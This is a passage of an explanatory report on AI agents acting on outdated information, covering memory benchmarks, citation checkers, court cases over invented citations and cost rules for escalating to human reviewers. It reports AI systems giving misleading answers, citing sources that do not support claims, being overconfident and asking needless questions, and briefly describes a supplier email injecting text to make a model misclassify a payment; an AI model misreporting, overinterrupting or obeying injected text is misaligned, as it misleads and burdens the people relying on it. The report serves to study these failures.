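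On STALE's full histories, unaudited drafts scored 39.5%. An earlier version of StateAuditor, which already checked in both directions, scored 68.6%. Adding the explicit proposals with their paired quotations raised this to 73.6%, a gain of 5 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.2). To test whether the extra model calls and evidence explained this gain, the researchers ran a control with the same evidence, rewriting method and number of calls, but without the proposals. It scored 69.2%, leaving 4.4 of the 5 points for the proposals themselves. Scores rose most on everyday requests, from about 66% to 78%. GPT-5.5 both helped to produce the answers and graded them, but a Gemini model that graded them separately found a similar gain.

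The code check barely improved accuracy, because the model rarely proposed a change with invalid quotations or dates. The code also can't determine whether a later statement replaces an earlier one. In one test, it passed all 290 pairs in which the quotations and dates were valid but the new statement didn't replace the old one. On a separate set of 120 harder scenarios, StateAuditor brought no significant gain.

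It also interrupts people too often. In conversations without any conflict, the full version rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to add a question for the user, and the grading models rated most of these questions unnecessary. A version that corrects answers but never asks questions rewrote only 3% and scored 72.3%. People who get so many needless questions will probably stop reading them, so the version that never asks may be safer in practice despite its slightly lower score.

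### Why escalation cannot depend on the model's own doubt

These scores are not error rates for deployed systems, and a purchasing agent, for example, could do better or worse than they suggest. Phukan and colleagues kept only questions on which a model without search would always fail. For Claude Opus 4.7, only 935 of the 10,390 candidate questions about deaths passed that filter. Models wrote the key conversations in STALE, and each scenario has one planted change, whereas a real customer's circumstances may change gradually or several times. The tests also graded written answers rather than the actions of an agent that could pay a claim, subject to a company's own freshness checks and permissions. Neither benchmark measured how often a model with outdated information asks a person for help.

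The failures still matter for how a company sets up escalation. Suppose the parts company's only rule is that the agent should ask the buyer whenever it is unsure about a price. Out of 100 orders based on outdated prices, the agent notices a problem with 70 and sends those to the buyer. The other 30 go straight to the supplier because the agent doesn't notice a problem. A more careful buyer wouldn't help, since the buyer never sees these orders.

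The company might not find out for a long time. The only outdated prices in the buyer's queue are the ones the agent caught, so the queue makes the agent look reliable. To estimate how many it misses, someone would have to check a sample of the orders it didn't flag. The agent's assurance that it has checked a price can't replace this check, as DeepSeek's answer about Iskenderian shows.

An agent's doubts are worth acting on, but a company also needs triggers that don't depend on them, such as an expired date, a changed version number or a mismatch with the supplier's list. For example, if a price sheet has a 30-day limit and is 40 days old, the system can hold the order however confident the agent is about the price.

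## Checking against a newer or independent source

After an expired date or a changed version number puts an order on hold, the system still has to cross-check the information to determine whether it is wrong. The cross-check should run automatically because models often don't look for changes unless prompted.

### The steps of a cross-check

Suppose the parts company's 40-day-old sheet lists a box of 100 steel bolts at $12.

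1. Identify the claim that the order depends on. Here it is "this supplier charges us $12 for a box of 100 steel bolts". A vaguer version, such as "this supplier is cheap", would be almost impossible to check.
2. Find the source with authority over that claim. For a list price this is the supplier's own list, and for a negotiated price it is the contract. The company should choose the source for each kind of fact in advance, or the agent may use whichever one it finds first.
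3. Match the subject and the attribute. The new price has to be for the same bolts, in the same quantity and currency. A price of $21 for a box of 200 doesn't contradict $12 for a box of 100.
4. Compare the values and the dates on which they apply. A list that takes effect on 1 May doesn't change the price of an order placed on 19 April.
5. Keep the old value, replace it or escalate. If the supplier's list still shows $12, the system keeps the price and records a new confirmation date. If the list shows a higher price that already applies, and no contract overrides it, the system replaces the old price and marks the sheet as superseded. If it can't tell which price applies, it asks the buyer.

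The order still needs approval after the price is replaced, since the buyer might not want the bolts at $21. Automatic systems most often fail at the third step, because they have to recognise that two differently worded records describe the same fact.

### Why similar wording doesn't reveal a change

Many memory systems compare sentences by turning each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how closely two lists align. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when they align perfectly. This works well for finding sentences on the same topic, but a sentence that changes "port 8000" to "port 8080" can score as more similar to the original than one that restates the same fact in new words. This is because the changed fact differs from the original by one word, while the restatement may differ in nearly all of them.

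*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* tested this on 98 labelled pairs. Changed facts had an average similarity of 0.812 to the original, and restated facts had 0.800. That difference is too small to matter in a sample this size, but the overlap is a serious problem for any system that relies on a similarity threshold. Even the best threshold found only 31% of the real restatements, and a third of the pairs it accepted were something else.

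The paper's alternative is to split each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, which is the value that can change. The rule is then:

If (subject, relation, old value) is on file and (subject, relation, new value) arrives, the new value supersedes the old one.

For example, in the statement "the SESSION_TIMEOUT setting is 1800 seconds", the subject is the setting, the relation is "is" and the object is "1800 seconds". If a later statement gives the value as 3600 seconds, the subject and relation match but the object differs, so the system closes the old entry and keeps it as history. A statement with the same object would be a repeat, and one whose subject and relation matched no stored fact would be a new fact.

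The subject of a stored fact must not contain its value. If a programmer renames the function "get_user_by_id" to "fetch_user", a system that uses the function's name as the subject will store two unrelated facts. The system needs a description that stays the same after the change, such as "the function that looks up a user record by primary key". A language model writes these descriptions, so the rule's inputs are unpredictable even though the rule itself is predictable.

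In four tests of 20 to 30 changes each, a small model using this rule averaged 99% accuracy, compared with 32% for plain retrieval. Part of that gap comes from plain retrieval declining to answer. When the model had to answer, plain retrieval gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases, and the rule reduced this to between 0% and 3%. Removing the rule from the new system lowered its accuracy to 33%, which is good evidence that the rule caused the improvement. The rule also added almost no delay. Retrieval took about 2.1 seconds with or without it, while methods that had a language model review the results took 16 to 18 seconds.

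These tests were unusually favourable because the old and new statements differed only in the value. The system recognised about 97% of changes in one of these template tests but only 44% in free prose. It scored 62% on the prose test, compared with 74% for retrieval with a language model reranking the results. The author, who was testing his own product, treated the prose test as flawed and left it out of the main results. However, a company's emails probably look more like that prose than like the templates.

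The rule also works only when a fact has one correct value at a time. If a supplier opens a second warehouse, applying the rule could wrongly mark the first warehouse's address as outdated.

### What it costs to keep only the current version

*StaleBench* tested several fixes on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The one that needs the least computation takes the two most similar statements and puts the newer one first. This raised the share of questions with the current fact ranked first from 46.4% to 92.5%, but didn't reliably improve the answers of the two models that then read the results.

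| What the model received | Current fact ranked first | Qwen2.5 correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions, ordered by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| All versions, newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| The same, with years shown | 92.5% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Old versions overwritten | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.4% |

The old statement was still in the results, and without dates the models couldn't tell which statement was current. In another comparison, two methods returned the same first statement for every question, but only one also returned old versions further down the list. Qwen2.5 answered 98.3% of the questions correctly without the old versions and 32.7% with them. Showing the years eliminated this difference. A purchasing system that gives its agent both the old and new prices should therefore label each with its date or remove the old one.

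Sorting by date also did much worse on facts that had changed more than once. It put the current version first for 96.7% of facts with two versions but only 53.3% of those with three or more, because the current version might not be among the two statements it sorted. This matters for purchasing because prices often change several times.

Overwriting avoids these problems, provided the system recognises that two statements describe the same fact. In one example, the first statement names Marcelo Ebrard and a later one says "Ebrard". When later statements used short names wherever possible, exact name matching fell from 97.2% to 16.9%. A complete list of alternative names raised this to 77.6%, and also using the list to interpret the question raised it to 91.2%.

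GLM-4.6, a language model, did worse at this matching than might be expected, reaching 84.6% with full names and 45.9% with short ones. This was mostly because it treated versions of one fact as separate facts. The comparison isn't quite fair because the model didn't have the list of names. It also needed 994 model calls for 995 statements. A company can avoid much of this work by giving every supplier and part an identification number.

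A system can either delete old versions or mark them as invalid. With good matching, both methods were equally accurate, but marking took about twice the storage (995 entries against 467). Deletion removes the history someone would need to review past orders, and if the system has mistakenly merged two different facts, nobody can undo it. For purchasing records, keeping the old versions is probably worth the extra storage.

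Marking facts as outdated helps only if the search uses the marks. In a test on 150 facts, Graphiti, a deployed memory system, correctly marked most of the outdated ones, but its default search didn't use the marks. That search ranked the current fact first 34.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after the researcher made it put valid entries first. A company should test its whole installed system, including search, before relying on a feature meant to remove old facts.

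### Checking claims that nobody has verified

A new claim often has no older version to compare with, so the system has to look for evidence. It first splits the claim into parts that can be true or false separately. *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses the example "A launched in 2024 and raised $10 million." A source that mentions only the launch supports half of the sentence, and a checker that gives the whole sentence one verdict could easily miss that the $10 million is unconfirmed.

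For each part, the checker must check that the cited source exists and that it supports the claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, describes a failure of each kind. One report correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion but linked to a page that had never existed. Another said that an investigation into Amazon closed in February 2024 and cited a real UK government page, but that page gave the date as 3 November. Overall, 10% to 20% of claims could not be confirmed from their citations.

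Good evidence from another source can show that a claim is true, but it doesn't make the original citation support that claim, so *CompareDR* (2026) records separate verdicts on the citation and on the fact. The possible verdicts include "partial" and "insufficient material", and a failure to download a source doesn't count as a contradiction.

Tools that check whether a source exists still make many mistakes. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33.

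| Tool | Problem references found, out of 33 | Valid references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools that found nearly every problem also flagged about half of the valid references. These false flags often came from errors in reading PDF files and gaps in the databases.

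A newer system, *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026), handles those gaps better. It compares a reference with database records field by field and treats a missing field as missing evidence, not as a contradiction. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, it found 378 of 467 bad references and wrongly flagged 54 of 2,889 valid ones. Without lookup, the same model also flagged 54 valid references but found only 120 of the bad ones. The full system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 46.7 points higher than that of the model without lookup. Lookup explains only part of this improvement, because replacing the step-by-step checks with a single judgement by the model, while keeping the same retrieved records, lowered the system's score by 19.8 points.

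Even a false-alarm rate of 1.9% creates a lot of work when invented references are rare. Badalova and Mayr cite an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 277 biomedical papers in early 2026. The papers in the audit averaged about 50 references each, so 277 papers would contain nearly 14,000. A tool with Tong and colleagues' false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 260 of them. It would also usefully flag some lesser errors, such as wrong authors, but a person would still have to check every flag. Two large AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, already pass flagged references to human reviewers.

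*CiteCheck* (2026) makes explicit that checking whether a source exists doesn't test whether it supports the claim. Early work on support, such as the 2023 benchmark ALCE, tested citations against passages the researchers had supplied. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) instead opened the live web pages that 14 models had cited in research reports. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

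The remaining claims may still be true, because the grading model also failed a claim if the page didn't mention it or left it uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, which may have lowered the scores when the citation was meant only for the last sentence. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support for GPT-5.4's claims fell from 79% to 17%, and support for Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only clicked through them would probably not have noticed the drop. The number of sources in an answer is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked it.

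### Copies and late reports

Two sources can agree because one copied the other. Suppose each of two price databases is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same price only 1% of the time, and they will give the same wrong figure even less often. If the second database copies the first, they will always agree, including the 10% of the time when both are wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence about the price.

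A second source confirms a value only if it obtained that value separately. A supplier's invoice could confirm a price list if the supplier's staff entered the price by hand, but not if the billing software read it from that list. A system can detect some copies by recording where each value came from. When it can't trace the origin, it should treat two matching records as one source.

The newest source can also be wrong, most simply when an old report arrives late. For a quarter of its facts, *StaleBench* delivered the current version before the outdated one. A system that kept whatever arrived last then fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. It had stored only the outdated version of those facts, so nothing in its memory contradicted it. A system that replaced a fact only when the incoming date was later stayed at 97.2%, but it fell to 48.8% when the researcher shuffled the dates. If the arrival order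 and the dates disagree about which price is newer, the system should keep both prices and check with the supplier.

### Air Canada's chatbot and its own web page

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another Air Canada page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets, applied within a week, and didn't get the reduction.

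In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that the correct information was available on the page its chatbot had linked to. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline hadn't explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

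An automatic cross-check could have caught the conflict between the chatbot's answer and the page it linked to before Moffatt saw the answer, but it would not have settled which was right. That depended on Air Canada's contract terms, known as its tariff, and the airline never gave the tribunal the relevant part. The tribunal also didn't explain in its decision where the chatbot's answer came from, so the answer may have been based on an old policy or made up.

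Before travelling, Moffatt spoke by phone to an Air Canada representative, who gave an approximate fare, but there is no evidence that they discussed whether Moffatt could apply afterwards. Talking to an employee does not check every claim a customer is relying on. In February 2023, when Moffatt had been asking for the money for almost three months, another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

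### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have good databases for checking whether a case exists, yet courts keep finding invented cases in filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public list of court decisions that address them. The list had 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the AI vendor Vaquill.

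Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the list mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore omits fake citations that nobody caught, and some of its growth could reflect judges looking more carefully.

Checking whether a cited case exists would catch only about half of the errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors by the company LawDistrict, in which 53% were citations to cases that don't exist. Another 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations. To find those, someone has to read the case. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that Charlotin's categories also include outdated authority, such as a case that a later court has overturned. Such a case is a superseded record that would pass both an existence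 check and a check of the quotation.

In a trademark case in New York, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that his response to the court's first order contained another false citation, and that a proposed brief he submitted later contained one more. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs against the lawyer. Repeating an AI review is a poor substitute for looking up the case because, like a copied database, it isn't an independent check.

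Small details can make an invented case look real. Cronkite News (2025) reported on an Arizona benefits appeal in which the judge found that 12 of 19 cited cases were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Three of those cases didn't exist but carried the initials of real judges. A reader who checked only whether the judges were real would have gained false confidence in the cases.

People still need to check answers from specialised legal tools that retrieve documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. It also mentions a state court rule under which filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Finding a case in a database isn't enough to meet that rule, since a real case can be cited for something it doesn't contain.

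### Conflicts that need a person

A cross-check can't settle a conflict between sources of equal authority. Suppose the supplier's price list gives $21 for the bolts and a signed letter from its sales manager, dated the same day, gives $18. The system shouldn't believe a price just because it is lower or arrived last. The buyer can call the supplier, and should then record which source has authority so that the same question doesn't come up on the next order.

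A person should also decide cases where it is unclear whether two records refer to the same thing. A new price from "Harlow Ltd" may or may not replace one from "Harlow Fasteners", and a wrong match could send the order to a different company. Tong and colleagues' system withholds a correction when several publications could fit a faulty reference. Similarly, a purchasing system should show the buyer both companies' details instead of choosing a match itself.

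Sometimes the agent can't reach a current source. The supplier's website may be down, or the newer record may be in a system the agent can't access, as with the unconnected military databases in the Minab case. A failed lookup neither confirms nor contradicts the old price. The buyer may know someone to call, but if nobody answers, the price is still unverified and its confirmation date should not change.

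## Deciding whether to proceed, check again or ask a person

When a cross-check leaves a price unverified, the system can place the order anyway, check again or ask the buyer. The best choice depends on how likely the price is to be wrong, how much a wrong price would cost, and how often the buyer would catch it.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule needs four quantities:

- **p** is the probability that the information is wrong.
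- **L** is the loss from acting on it if it is wrong.
- **d** is the share of such errors that the reviewer catches.
- **C** is the cost of the review, including the delay.

If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the company pays C every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is C + (1 − d)pL. Asking is cheaper when

C + (1 − d)pL < pL

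which simplifies to

d × p × L > C

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents.

Suppose nobody has confirmed the bolt price in the 40 days since the clerk recorded it, and prices like this one change at a rate of 0.005 a day. The chance that the price has changed is then p = 1 − e^(−0.005 × 40), or about 0.18. Suppose also that a wrong price would cost the company $2,000 and that a review by the buyer costs $60. If the buyer catches 80% of wrong prices, a review prevents an average loss of 0.8 × 0.18 × $2,000, or about $290, so it is worth asking. If the buyer catches only 13.6%, the rate in an experiment described in a later section, a review prevents an average loss of about $49, which is less than it costs.

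These inputs are only illustrative, but the rule can also be used to check how far off they could be before the decision changes. With the other figures fixed, asking is worthwhile if the buyer catches more than about 17% of wrong prices. The rule also gives an expiry limit for prices. If the buyer catches 80% of wrong prices, the company should start asking when a price is about 8 days old. If the buyer catches 13.6%, it should wait until about 50 days. A company with poor reviewers should therefore ask them less often, though a cautious manager might do the opposite.

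A company can estimate most of these quantities from its own work. It can estimate p by rechecking a sample of old prices. For C, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. A purchasing team would also have to add the cost of delay. For d, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

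The rule so far ignores the sound orders that a reviewer stops by mistake. If the reviewer wrongly stops a share f of them, at a cost of F each, asking is worthwhile when

d × p × L > C + f × (1 − p) × F

If the 80% buyer wrongly stops 5% of sound orders and each wrongly stopped order costs $300 in delays, these mistakes add about $12 to the cost of a review. But if the buyer wrongly stops 30% and each one idles a production line at a cost of $1,000, they add about $246, which is more than the $230 the company would otherwise have gained from asking.

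### The reject option and learning to defer

The simple version of this rule is close to one that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. Chow gave the classifier a "reject option", which let it decline to answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the general rule that a classifier should reject a case when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2, the classifier should answer only when one category has a probability above 0.8.

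DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same kind of threshold for language models. An agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − C/L. For the bolt order, that is 1 − 60/2,000 = 0.97, so even an agent that is 96% sure should ask. This assumes that escalation always fixes the error (d = 1). With the buyer's d of 13.6%, the threshold drops to about 0.78, so the agent, which has an 82% chance of being right, should go ahead.

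Learning to defer drops the assumption that the reviewer is perfect. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to a 2018 criticism that rejection methods ignore how well the person performs. A system that learns to defer estimates, for each case, how likely the model and the person are to be right. This matters when the same cases are hard for both. If a contract is so badly drafted that the buyer can't interpret it either, the agent has good reason to stop the order but little reason to send it to that buyer.

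Alves and colleagues also account for differences in the cost of errors and limits on reviewers' time. Their system predicts how likely each fraud analyst is to judge an alert correctly, then assigns alerts within each analyst's workload limit. In tests with nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The analysts were simulated because few public datasets contain several people's decisions.

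The exact meaning of the reviewer's accuracy matters more than it might seem. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies an agent that can hand a task to a stronger model, which does the task afresh and gets it right with probability q. Once the agent has finished its own work, it should escalate if its chance of being right is below q − C/L. In the notation used here, that means

p > (1 − q) + C/L

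With q = 0.8, the bolt order would need a p above 0.23 to justify escalating it. Its p is lower, so the agent should place the order. The earlier rule favoured asking a buyer with d = 0.8, but the results differ because the stronger model also gets 20% of the sound orders wrong. The rule with false stops gives exactly Shaikh's threshold if d = q, f = 1 − q and F = L.

A buyer who examines the existing price and the evidence against it may ruin far fewer sound orders than someone who starts again. So a company can't use a reviewer's overall accuracy on one task as d. It needs to know how often the reviewer catches bad orders and how often they block good ones.

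### Checking again before asking

An automatic check is often a better next step because it costs little. Suppose a second cross-check costs $1, detects 90% of changed prices and never flags an unchanged one. If it finds no difference, the chance that the bolt price is wrong drops from 18% to about 2%. Asking the 80% buyer would then prevent an average loss of only $35, so the order can go ahead. If the check fails because the website is down, p stays at 18%, and the system should ask.

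The check also doesn't need to establish the exact price. In *SafeCommit* (2026), an agent acts only if the action is safe in every situation in a set of plausible ones. Otherwise, it looks for evidence about the situations where the action would be unsafe, or takes a more conservative action. For example, if the bolts could plausibly cost from $12 to $14 and the buyer has authorised up to $15, the agent can order without finding out the exact price. If $21 is also plausible, it should check for that price specifically. The protection depends on which situations are in the set, since an agent that never considers $21 won't check for it.

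### Confidence, stakes and age as triggers

Most systems use simpler triggers than an estimate of d × p × L. The table applies two of them to five orders, using the 80% buyer, the $60 review and the same rate of price changes. The stakes trigger fires when the possible loss is above $1,000, and the age trigger fires when the price is more than 30 days old.

| Possible loss | Age of price | Average loss prevented by asking | Worth asking? | Stakes trigger | Age trigger |
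|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 40 days | $290 | Yes | Asks | Asks |
| $10,000 | 5 days | $198 | Yes | Asks | Proceeds |
| $600 | 29 days | $65 | Yes | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| $200 | 40 days | $29 | No | Proceeds | Asks |
| $2,000 | 1 day | $8 | No | Asks | Proceeds |

Each trigger uses only one part of the calculation. Asking the buyer when either one fires would catch both large losses, but it would also send them two orders that aren't worth reviewing and still miss the $600 order.

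Model confidence could in principle supply p for every order and account for reasons other than age, but models estimate it badly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. They told each model how accurate a simple predictor was on cases like the one at hand, then asked whether it would act on its prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. A company that switched between these two models, which come from the same family, could greatly change its buyer's workload.

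The researchers also inferred the models' estimates of their own accuracy when they had no such figure. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments.

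Telling a model how bad errors are helps if the model also reasons about it. When the prompt stated that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct escalation decisions rose only from 62% to 64%, but with extended reasoning it reached 79%. With both the prompt statement and extended reasoning, GPT-5-mini rose from 65% to 87%. Training Qwen on worked calculations of this trade-off brought it to nearly 100%, provided it still received the accuracy figure. The training taught it to apply the rule but not to work out the accuracy, so without that figure it made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

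Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, found that this worked fairly well on school mathematics but was nearly useless on medical exam questions. When all 20 of Qwen3-4B's answers to a medical question agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. The study tested small models, but a larger one would have a similar problem with a stale price, because all 20 answers would rely on the same old record.

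Shaikh's mathematical analysis suggests that better-calibrated estimates help more than a cleverer escalation rule, because the most damaging cases are those where the agent is confidently wrong. The first test on real models was small and used a stronger model as the helper, so it offers little evidence about human reviewers.

Triggers based on stakes don't rely on the model's judgement. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It advises against letting a language model make the final risk classification if the model reads the same untrusted content as the request. A supplier's email could contain text that leads the model to classify a payment as low-risk, but a fixed spending limit would apply regardless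 of the email's content.

Reversibility reduces L, but less than it appears to, because someone has to notice the error in time. If the supplier allows free cancellation for a day but someone catches only half of the wrong orders by then, the expected loss from a wrong price is still $1,000, and asking the 80% buyer still prevents about $145. A stale price is easy to miss because the order looks normal until the invoice arrives. A company should treat an action as reversible only if it has a way to find the error before the deadline.

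In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the agent escalates if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. Even a confident agent must therefore escalate actions that are irreversible or over the limit. But none of these conditions covers the age of the information, so an agent that is wrongly confident in an old price could still place a small, cancellable order every day. Adding an expiry limit for information would cover this case.

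### ERRAND and the value of rechecking

An agent that holds many old facts has to decide which ones to recheck first. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, a study from September 2026, treat each recheck as an action that takes time away from the agent's task. Their formula for the growing suspicion that an unchecked fact has changed is

q(t) = q∞ + (q(0) − q∞) × e^(−(λ + μ)t), where q∞ = λ / (λ + μ)

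q(t) is the probability, after time t, that the fact no longer holds, which is the p in the purchasing example. The fact changes at rate λ and changes back at rate μ. If someone has just confirmed the fact and it never changes back, q(0) and μ are both zero, and the formula becomes 1 − e^(−λt), which gave 0.18 for the bolts. If old prices also returned at a rate of 0.005 a day, as they might after a sale, the probability at 40 days would be about 0.16. It would never exceed 0.5.

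Wu and colleagues also show that a recheck is worth most at a middling level of doubt. Suppose that using the old bolt price would save the company $500 if it is still right and cost $2,000 if it is wrong. The value of finding out is whichever is smaller:

q × $2,000 or (1 − q) × $500

This peaks at $400 when q is 0.2. At 0.02 it is only $40, because the price is almost certainly fine. At 0.9 it is $50, because the agent should already have stopped using the price. The rule d × p × L > C doesn't account for the last case, because it only compares asking with going ahead. When a price is almost certainly out of date, the agent should get a new one instead of asking the buyer whether the old one is still right.

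ERRAND also uses evidence from the agent's ordinary work, which needs no separate check. When a task relies on a fact, the result can confirm or refute it, much as an invoice can show whether last week's price was right. The system saves separate rechecks for doubtful facts that the agent's current work won't test but that later tasks will probably need.

The researchers tested this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, in a simulated world where paths closed and settings and prices changed without announcement. The agent started with 26 correct items of knowledge and worked for 2,000 steps. When it never rechecked, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that used knowledge that was still correct and 6.3% of the steps that used knowledge that had changed. The table shows overall success when the agent could use at most 12 actions per 100 steps for rechecking.

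| How the agent chose its rechecks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rechecks | 51.1% |
| At random | 60.8% |
| On a fixed schedule | 61.4% |
| As soon as any doubt arose | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% |

With no limit on rechecks, the agent that rechecked at every doubt spent 70.7% of its steps on them and still did 4.5 points worse than ERRAND with the limit. Without a limit, ERRAND spent 11.0% of its steps on rechecks.

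Age alone was a poor guide to what to recheck. When the researchers reduced ERRAND's ranking to age alone, success fell from 71.3% to 64.7%. It fell to 58.3% when they kept the full ranking but gave it badly calibrated uncertainty estimates. A schedule based on published half-lives for different kinds of facts scored 68.3% when facts changed at about the expected speed, but 46.7% when they didn't. A company that copies its expiry limits from someone else's figures could have the same problem.

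The researchers designed both the system and the simulated world, in which facts changed back and forth just as their formula assumes. The agent also did the rechecking itself. A buyer's recheck costs more and may miss the error, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to human review. Rechecking should still be less valuable near certainty, since that follows from the costs and not from who does the checking.

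### Agents that check the wrong records

When models can check only a few records and must choose which ones, they often choose the wrong ones. Nakayashiki's August 2026 study, which includes the purchasing experiment described earlier, measured this with sixteen models. In the main scenario, an agent again has six memories and two lookups, and must respond to a competitor's price cut. One memory warns against reusing a certain discount because customers left after it was last offered, but a later record withdraws the warning.

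Six models opened the record behind a withdrawn warning in only about a fifth of the trials. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text, the models opened the same record about 70% of the time. The warning seems to have looked settled to the models, so they used their lookups elsewhere. As a result, they followed the withdrawn warning in about three quarters of the trials.

In the main run and its first repeat, the models chose the action that the newer record supported in all 69 trials in which they had opened it themselves. When the experimenter assigned one of the two lookups to that record, correct decisions rose by 61 to 81 points across five runs with these models, and by 62 points with ten other models. The models found the record in 17% of trials when they had two lookups and in 89% when they had four.

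A company usually won't know in advance which record matters, so Nakayashiki also tried instructions that didn't identify it. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory had no clear benefit, perhaps because three of the six memories had newer records and the dates couldn't show which of the three affected the decision. Telling the models to check the oldest memories first didn't help either.

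A single sentence telling the models to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the options did help. With two lookups, they opened the right record in nearly every trial, and correct decisions rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. The test was favourable because the outdated warning concerned the most tempting action. In a store where most prohibitions are current, the same instruction could waste many checks. But it fits the decision rule, since a memory that could reverse the decision has a high L. A purchasing agent with time for two checks should probably start with the records that would change what it orders, even if others are older.

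### How many escalations a reviewer can handle

So far, each order has had the buyer to itself. In practice orders share the buyer's time, and each one sent for review delays others. Saketos and colleagues add this delay to the cost of escalation. For a queue of b cases, the rule becomes

d × p × L > C + W(b)

where W(b) is the extra waiting cost that one more case creates. It grows with the queue, so a busy reviewer should receive only cases with more at stake or a higher chance of error. If the queue adds $40, for example, the $600 order in the earlier table is no longer worth a review, while the $2,000 order with the 40-day-old price still is. In the researchers' tests, methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when reviews were slow. When every review finished immediately, they did about as well.

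Their model assumes that the reviewer is always right, so d stays at 1 throughout the day. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) instead let accuracy change with workload. In one of their simulated patterns, a reviewer's accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% as they warm up and then falls towards 50% as they tire. They also cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. Their system learns to save the reviewer for hard cases and to stop sending even those once the reviewer is too tired to do better than the model. It was more accurate than either the model or the reviewer alone, but nobody has shown that real reviewers' accuracy follows these patterns.

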